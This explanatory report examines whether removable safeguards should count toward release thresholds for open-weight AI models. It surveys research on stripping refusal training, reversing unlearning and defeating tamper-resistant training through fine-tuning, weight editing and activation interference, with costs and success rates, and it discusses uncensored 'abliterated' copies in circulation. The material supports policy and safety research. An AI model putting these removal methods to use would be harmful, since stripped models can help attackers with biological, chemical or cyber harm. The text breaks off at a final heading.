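# Whether removable safeguards should count when deciding to release an AI model's weights

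## What does it mean to count a safeguard toward a release threshold?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People worry that the most capable of these models could be misused, especially to help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Many developers have promised not to release a model whose risk exceeds a certain level. For an open-weight model, that level is the release threshold.

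Developers also add safeguards to their models, such as training them to decline dangerous requests, and these make the models look less risky. But someone who has the weights can remove many of these safeguards. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether a developer should still count removable safeguards as reducing the risk when comparing it with the threshold.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the permanence of release

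A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the result. The developer finds them through training, which involves running the model over vast quantities of text and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and large enough computers can run it.

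Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a university on a language barely covered by its original training data. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in its 2024 report on open models that customising a finished model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch, and it expected the gap to widen. This ease of customisation accounts for much of the value of open weights and much of the trouble with them, because the same procedure can teach a model to draft contracts or to stop refusing harmful requests.

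Most open-weight models are not open source in the full sense, because their developers don't release the training data or training code. This makes little difference for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

A developer cannot take a release back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls release one-directional because the owner of a closed model can open it at any time, but nobody can close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files still has them and can post them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users share pieces of a file directly with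 one another, so there was no central copy to delete. The NTIA saw a partial exception for very large or heavily used models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres whose operators can be served with legal demands.

A developer that finds a flaw after releasing a model's weights can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it, and the flawed version stays in circulation. The developer also cannot see who is using the model or for what. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that these limits make every step a developer takes before release more important.

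Modified copies of a model's weights are as permanent as the original. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of recipient: ordinary users who don't modify the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with nearly the resources of the model's developer. They point out that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result, after which an ordinary user only needs to download it.

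### Release thresholds and two rules for applying them

A frontier safety framework is a document setting out how a developer will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most existing frameworks stem from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to deploy a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company must not deploy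 the model.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. The median framework received about 18% of the available marks.

The process usually has two stages, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The developer first tests whether the model has an ability that could enable severe harm, such as substantially assisting someone in developing a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, estimates how well they work and judges whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. A safeguard's credit is the reduction in risk that the developer attributes to it.

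Counting a safeguard toward a release threshold is natural when the model's weights will stay on the developer's own computers, but for an open-weight model it can be interpreted in two ways.

Under a "residual-risk rule", a model passes if the risk that remains after the developer credits all its safeguards is below the threshold. Under a "stripped-weights rule", it passes only if the risk of its stripped weights is below the threshold. Stripped weights are the model without its removable safeguards, which are all the protections a recipient can switch off, delete or train away.

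Let S be the risk of the stripped weights, C the credit for removable safeguards, and T the threshold. The residual-risk rule permits release when S − C < T, and the stripped-weights rule permits it when S < T. Both rules permit the release of a model that is harmless even when stripped, and neither permits the release of one so dangerous that its safeguards cannot bring it under the threshold. They disagree exactly when T ≤ S < T + C. This range has width C, so more models fall into it as a developer gives removable safeguards more credit.

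Take an invented case. A developer has decided to publish no model that can guide a novice through more than 20 out of 100 test tasks in hazardous biology. Its new model, with no safeguards, manages 45. Refusal training brings the figure down to 12, and a filter that ships in the same download brings it down to 3. Under the residual-risk rule the developer compares 3 with 20 and publishes. Under the stripped-weights rule it compares 45 with 20 and does not. Both figures are accurate. A novice who runs the package as supplied gets through 3 tasks, and one who leaves out the filter and uses a copy without the refusals gets through 45. (Real thresholds are seldom this tidy. The Frontier Model Forum's phrase "substantially assisting" leaves room for argument before anyone has mentioned safeguards.)

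The Seoul text has the form of the residual-risk rule but does not specify how large C should be. Under the text, signatories should also consider how effective their mitigations are against "foreseeable use and misuse", and a developer could reasonably count removing a safeguard as foreseeable misuse. If that developer also thinks removal is easy, it may set C at zero, and the two rules then lead to the same decision. The stripped-weights rule is therefore the residual-risk rule with C fixed at zero in advance, so developers cannot argue for a higher value, including an intermediate one that reflects the effort of removal.

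Tse and colleagues want developers to apply a stricter standard than either and assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. That can exceed what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because fine-tuning can add capabilities as well as remove refusals. Testers estimate this worst case through malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model to be as capable as possible at a harmful task and then measure the result.

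Some developers compare the threshold with marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that from existing models and tools. A dangerous model may add little marginal risk if equally dangerous weights are already public, though Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one.

### Where a safeguard sits

How much of a safeguard remains after someone downloads the weights depends largely on where the safeguard is. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, while others are part of them and affect the model's behaviour, its knowledge, or its resistance to later change.

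Safeguards outside the weights are filters and safeguard models. A filter may be as simple as a list of forbidden terms. A safeguard model is a second AI model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and estimates the probability that the content breaks a policy. Surrounding software then blocks content that scores too high. Meta publishes a safeguard model called Llama Guard, and Google publishes one called ShieldGemma. A recipient can remove any of these safeguards by not running it, which takes no training or special skill, and the main model still works. Tse and colleagues still see some use in bundling safeguard models with the weights, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give honest companies a starting point for their own protections.

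Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, either by showing it many examples of such requests answered with a polite refusal or by rewarding it during training for refusing. This changes the weights, so the safeguard is included in the download. But it leaves the underlying ability in place, and a model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may still contain everything it would need to explain it. A recipient can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, or avoid them in a single conversation by wording a request so that the model fails to recognise it as harmful. Refusals can also weaken when a recipient with no bad intent fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose.

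A developer can instead target what the model knows. In unlearning, the developer takes a finished model that has absorbed hazardous material and trains it further so that it loses that knowledge. A recipient can reverse this by training the model on a modest amount of relevant material. The knowledge may come back faster than a model new to the subject could learn it, because unlearning methods often hide knowledge without deleting it.

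In data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous documents out of the training data, so the model never learns their contents. Someone who receives the weights then has no safeguard to remove. To add the missing knowledge, they must find the material and either train the model on it or supply it during use, for example as documents to search. Filtering can also exclude useful knowledge, since much of the biology that could help an attacker would help a vaccine researcher too. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a model may still develop a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless-looking sources that the filter let through.

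Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the other safeguards harder to remove. During training, the developer simulates later attempts to modify the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail or take much longer. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as making the effort needed to remove a safeguard closer to that of retraining the whole model than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning. A recipient who wants to remove the safeguard must train for longer, use more data, or find a kind of modification that the developer did not prepare for.

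Filters, safeguard models and refusal training all belong to C, the credit that the stripped-weights rule disallows. Unlearning does too if a little fine-tuning reverses it. Filtering the training data lowers S, the risk of the stripped weights, so it helps a developer under either rule. Tamper-resistant training could in principle move a safeguard from C to S. Whether it does in practice has to be tested, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to break it.

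### Why hosted models are a different case

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests and receive answers through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other software), but they have no access to the weights.

When a provider hosts the model, a filter that a downloader could leave out runs on a machine the user cannot reach. The provider can also check who its customers are, limit how much they use the model, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Most of these measures are unavailable once the weights are public. If someone finds a new way around the refusals, the provider can change the model or the filter for all users at once, or withdraw the model while it works on a fix.

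Users get past hosted safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and where a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through its API, some can weaken its refusals that way. The credit a provider claims for its safeguards is therefore also an estimate, but the provider can keep checking it against what users do and act when it proves too high. The developer of an open-weight model makes its estimate once, at release. The safeguards in the published files then stay the same while outsiders keep looking for better ways to remove them.

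For this reason, one model may need two verdicts, one for its hosted service and one for its open weights. DeepSeek adopted this approach in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that the company now assesses the two separately and, before publishing a model, tests it without the protections that run only on DeepSeek's own servers.

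## How much do refusal training and bundled safeguard models protect once weights are public?

Most developers of leading open-weight models train them to refuse harmful requests, and some publish a safeguard model to run alongside the main model. Research since 2023 has found that refusal training gives very little protection against a recipient who wants to remove it. A safeguard model gives no protection against someone who doesn't run it. Both still help people who leave them in place.

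### What refusal training leaves untouched

Refusal training changes a model's responses without removing the knowledge it has learned. *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the pilot run of a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help a terrorist, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that help it gives.

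Refusals can fail even when nobody has modified the weights. In the same pilot, almost a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's open-weight model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai with an interest in that contrast. But if the figures for GLM-5.3 are even roughly right, that model's safeguards deserve little credit even when intact.

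A safeguard model is even easier to remove than refusal training, because a recipient can simply not run it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats filters as unable to constrain anyone with direct access to a model. The paper does use Llama Guard, but only to discard candidate test questions that it rated safe. Labels that mark text or images as machine-made have a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted provider can attach them to everything its service produces, while someone running the model themselves can leave them off.

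### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that refusal training is easy to undo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta had put through repeated safety training, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They assembled 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4, a stronger model, grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

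Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the test instructions before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and 80% after 50. With 10 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the models to refuse. None of the test instructions had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the damage extended well beyond the subjects of the new examples. Qi and colleagues concluded that this kind of safety training changes a model only fairly superficially.

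They also found that people can remove refusals by accident. They fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary, useful instructions, which a company might use to make a model better at following orders. With one collection, Alpaca, Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Other harmless collections had similar effects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose what it learned in safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. They give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts the developer's original safety work and doesn't notice that much of it has gone.

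Both models are now obsolete, but the evidence suggests that newer models' refusals hold no better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early result in which a team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a far more capable model, at about $1,200. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

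Removal can also be quick. Curry (2026) reported in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that researchers removed the protections from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes. In the broadest recent test, researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026).

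The cost of removing refusals may have risen as models have grown, but it is still tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Tse and colleagues see a higher barrier at the frontier, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But the cost of running such a model is the same for someone who uses it with its refusals intact, so it is a reason to think the stripped weights are less dangerous, not that the refusals offer more protection.

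### The expert assessments

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which reviews research on safeguards up to November 2025, describes the industry's usual strategy as defence in depth. Since every safeguard has flaws, developers combine several, hoping that one will stop what another misses. The first layer is training, followed by filters around the deployed model, monitoring of its use, and finally society's own ability to absorb harm. This strategy works much less well for open weights, because protection then depends mostly on training, which fine-tuning can undermine.

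The update says technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". It reports that people have modified many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model and not just change its behavior. The update also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

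The 2026 edition of the full report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, again finds that retraining can disable safeguards, and adds that their effectiveness in real use is not well understood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls the safeguards on released weights "relatively easy to remove". All of these documents synthesize existing research, so their agreement shows that the experts accept the experiments, but shouldn't count as further experimental evidence.

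### Measuring the safety gap

If removal is this easy, a developer needs to know how much more dangerous the model becomes without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI built software to measure this. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. In terms of the release threshold, this gap is an estimate of the full credit C that a developer would claim if it assumed that nobody would ever remove the safeguards.

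Ideally one would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. No such test exists, as far as Dombrowski and colleagues know, and publishing one would be hazardous. They instead multiply two simpler measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote new requests for this measure, with 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks, and used an automated grader to tell answers from refusals.

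The study covered two model families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). All of it ran on a single machine with eight high-end processors. The table shows the biology results before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last column is the safety gap, calculated from the other four columns.

| Model | Accuracy, as released | Accuracy, stripped | Compliance, as released | Compliance, stripped | Safety gap |
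|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
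| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Removing the refusals barely changes accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. Removal is so effective because the refusals blocked access to the models' knowledge without reducing it.

Dombrowski and colleagues' main finding is that the gap widens with scale. The trend holds in both families, though not at every step. In Llama, this is mostly because larger models know more. In Qwen, it is also because the small models barely refuse dangerous requests. As released, the 1.5-billion-parameter version answered three quarters of them, so fine-tuning had little protection to remove. The 0.5-billion version became less dangerous after fine-tuning, apparently because the training damaged it.

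A small gap therefore does not by itself show that a model is safe to release. The older Llama 3.1 70B, which Dombrowski and colleagues tested but left out of their charts, answered 39% of the biology requests as released. Its gap is about 0.34, close to the 1-billion-parameter model's, but once stripped it is twice as dangerous by this measure. A developer assessing the risk of release would have to look at the stripped score as well as the gap.

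The comparison between the smallest and largest Llama models is the most relevant to thresholds. As released, they score about 0.01 and 0.03, so a developer who tested only those versions might conclude that a 400-fold increase in size made almost no difference. A residual-risk rule that gives full credit for refusals would likewise treat the two models as about equally safe. With the safeguards removed, they score 0.33 and 0.68.

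Does removal spoil the model for other purposes? Fine-tuning often did so to some extent. On 100 harmless trivia questions the quality score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.93 to 0.70, though the 405-billion-parameter model lost only 0.05. But a cheaper method, which changes the weights directly and needs no training, left the 8-billion model's quality at 0.92 and raised its compliance with biology requests to 98%. (Dombrowski and colleagues could not get this method to work well on the largest Llama model or the smallest Qwen.)

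They also repeated Qi and colleagues' test of accidental erosion and found a larger loss of refusals. Fine-tuning on just 50 examples with safe answers, many of them outright refusals, raised the biology compliance of Llama 3.1 8B from about zero to 74%, and that of the 405-billion-parameter model from 3% to 60%. The toolkit tunes its training settings automatically, and the test questions differ from those used in 2023, so refusals could erode less when a typical company fine-tunes a model. Even so, a developer can't assume that refusals will survive fine-tuning by well-meaning customers.

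The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores. A model that guessed at random on every question of a four-option test would still score 0.25 on average. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from guiding someone through a real attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. They studied only two model families, neither trained to resist tampering.

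### Stripped copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one ready-made. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", indicating that the safeguards are off. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of "abliterated" models alone at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count uploads, so they don't show how many distinct models there are or how many people use them.

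Once someone shares a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, others can use it without paying to remove them again. If one person spends $1,200 on the removal and 10,000 people download the result, the cost comes to 12 cents each. The important question for a release decision is then whether anyone will remove the safeguards and share the result. Suppose that 100,000 people download a model and that each has, independently, a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 99.995%. These figures are invented and real people influence one another, but for a popular model the probability will nearly always be close to 100%.

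In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November Stokel-Walker found other stripped versions still on the site, including one from the same uploader, who advertised that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more.

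Weidmann has a point, since many users presumably want a model that won't lecture them about fiction or medicine. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly use them to power malicious services. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this falls well short of offering such models to everyone.

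### What the safeguards still do

The case for shipping these safeguards is strongest for people who never handle the weights. When a bank or hospital runs an open-weight model as a service, its customers can send requests but can't alter the model or switch off a filter, so the refusals and the safeguard model work much as they would on the original developer's servers. A small firm that would never have built its own filter can also adapt the bundled one to its business.

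Another advantage of a separate safeguard model is that fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. If the school in Qi and colleagues' example accidentally wrecked its tutor's refusals, a filter on the tutor's answers would keep working. The school could also protect some of the refusals by adding safety examples to its training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of these into the Alpaca collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

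Refusals also prevent accidents for people who run the official copy at home. Someone who asks a careless question about household chemicals, or whose child is using the computer, is better off with a model that declines to give dangerous instructions. Refusals deter some casual misuse too, because a person acting on impulse may give up at the first one, although finding a copy with refusals removed takes only a little time and some willingness to run a stranger's files. How much this small obstacle should count depends partly on whom it is likely to stop, and release thresholds are mainly meant to address people planning something that takes far more effort than a download.

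## Can protection be built into the weights so that it is hard to remove?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore tried removing the knowledge from finished models (unlearning), training safeguards to survive later tampering, and filtering the knowledge out of the training data. Outsiders have easily undone most published examples of unlearning and tamper-resistant training. Data filtering has held up much longer under attack, but this has been shown only in models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

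### Unlearning

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers the hazardous subject, such as research on enhanced pandemic viruses, and the retain set covers what the model should keep, such as general biology. The developer then trains the finished model to make this sum as small as possible:

F(θ) + α · R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. F stays high as long as the model can still handle the hazardous text, R rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and α is the importance the developer gives to those other abilities.

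Unlearning methods differ mainly in how they define F. The simplest rewards the model for predicting hazardous text badly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a subtler method called RMU, which later researchers have often used as a yardstick. RMU works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next as it processes a text. If h(x) stands for the activations that text x produces, h₀(x) for those it produced before unlearning, and r for a fixed random list of numbers, then

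F = average of ‖h(x) − r‖² over the forget set

R = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Training therefore pushes the activations for hazardous text towards noise and holds all the others where they were.

The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that Dombrowski and colleagues later used to measure the safety gap. Unlearning looks successful when a model's WMDP score falls close to the 25% expected from guessing and its score on a general exam barely changes.

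RMU does well by this standard. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after RMU had been applied to it. RMU had lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 10 examples from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material. The biology score went back up to 61.6%. Those examples could not have taught the model the missing biology, so most of it must still have been in the weights. They also recovered the knowledge without changing the weights, by interfering with the model's internal calculations while it ran, which brought the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original score.

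For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. It scored 57.0% after fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples, so RMU did no better than refusal training on this test. A second unlearning method, NPO, was somewhat more resistant, with a score of 52.7%, but fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored all three models' performance. Unlearning worked better when the researchers tried to read answers directly from the models' intermediate layers, which yielded 48.2% for the refusal-trained model and 31.8% for the RMU model. This advantage matters little against someone who can fine-tune the model instead.

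Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that any model can relearn a subject if somebody teaches it. They object that the recovery is fast and needs no hazardous material. An attacker who can use a few pages of ordinary biology avoids the real obstacle of finding and preparing a collection of dangerous research.

Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology. None prevented relearning once the testers had tried enough learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a sturdier method but warns that practitioners may trust it too much, because its experiments focus on relearning rather than other attacks.

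### Training against simulated attacks

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed an early form of tamper-resistant training, meant to raise the computing power, data and talent needed to adapt a model to a harmful task while leaving the model useful for its intended purpose. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a method closer to RMU that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. The paper reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

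The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied it to Llama 3 8B in the following steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which need not resist tampering.
2. Make a temporary copy of the model and attack it with 64 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.
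3. Measure how much hazardous ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attack would have achieved less, and how to change them so that ordinary abilities survive. Make a small adjustment that combines the two.
5. Discard the copy and start again from step 2 with another attack. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

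λ₁ · E[L(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L is low when the attacked model remains bad at the hazardous subject. R is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were after step 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims, and the researchers set them to 4 and 1 for biology. Unlike ordinary unlearning, which scores the model in its current state, the first term scores it after a simulated attack.

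It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate this by treating the attack's effect as a fixed shift. They calculate the correction for the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

The choice of L mattered a great deal. Earlier work had rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They switched to rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its guesses over many possible next words. In their training runs, the simulated attacker then failed at every step of the attack.

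They tested the finished biology model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the chemistry and cybersecurity models against 24. The attacks varied in data, learning rate and type of fine-tuning, and most ran for 500 steps. The table gives scores as percentages, and the post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks. The general score comes from the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General score, no safeguard | General score, TAR |
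|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these figures, TAR kept out nearly all the knowledge that the attacks restored to the RMU model, but it lowered the general score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that drop in a product that competes on such scores. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping out knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against an ordinary refusal-trained one.

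Tamirisa and colleagues noted that some attacks still worked, particularly ones that train a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, or that use learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They thought later work could defend against such attacks.

### What happened when others retested the defences

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 experiments on refusal training, and a group from Princeton and Google retested RepNoise and TAR on the models that the methods' developers had published (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024). They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their methods could resist.

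Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks. The RepNoise tests had always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so the researchers shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same Llama 2 model without RepNoise. For TAR, they used the original code to rerun three attacks on the biology model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with a score of about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the unprotected model's score. The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the first tests were accurate but covered too few of the possible outcomes.

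An attacker can try again after a failure. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who tests it once will probably conclude that the defence holds, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

Qi and colleagues then made the attacks more reliable through small changes, replacing the original papers' training software with a standard package and slightly adjusting the training settings. They traced part of TAR's protection to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which damaged the model before it could recover any knowledge. An attack that stayed stable through those steps recovered most of the knowledge. This instability resembles the failure that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by changing L.

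The protection in one early version of TAR failed without any attack. The model scored near 25% on biology questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found a larger loss of ordinary ability than the original paper had reported, and the TAR model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

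They also repeated the check that had exposed RMU's weakness. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour, and fine-tuning on the retain set restored much of the TAR model's hazardous biology knowledge. Both methods had therefore hidden the behaviour or knowledge without removing it.

Part of the overstatement came from how Tamirisa and colleagues summarised their results. By the version that Qi and colleagues retested, the number of attacks on the biology model had grown to 28, of which 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same data. The headline figure was the average over all 28, which is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. If 25 attacks left a model at 25% and three restored it to 70%, the average would be just under 30%. That looks like a strong defence, but anyone who found one of the three could restore the model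 to 70%.

Qi and colleagues compare this with the way testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows what protection to expect, even though the safe can still be opened. Qi and colleagues want developers of tamper-resistant models to be equally specific about the attacks they have tested. They also accept that a defence which fails in the worst case may still make attacks harder for some attackers.

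### Why prompting is not enough to test a safeguard

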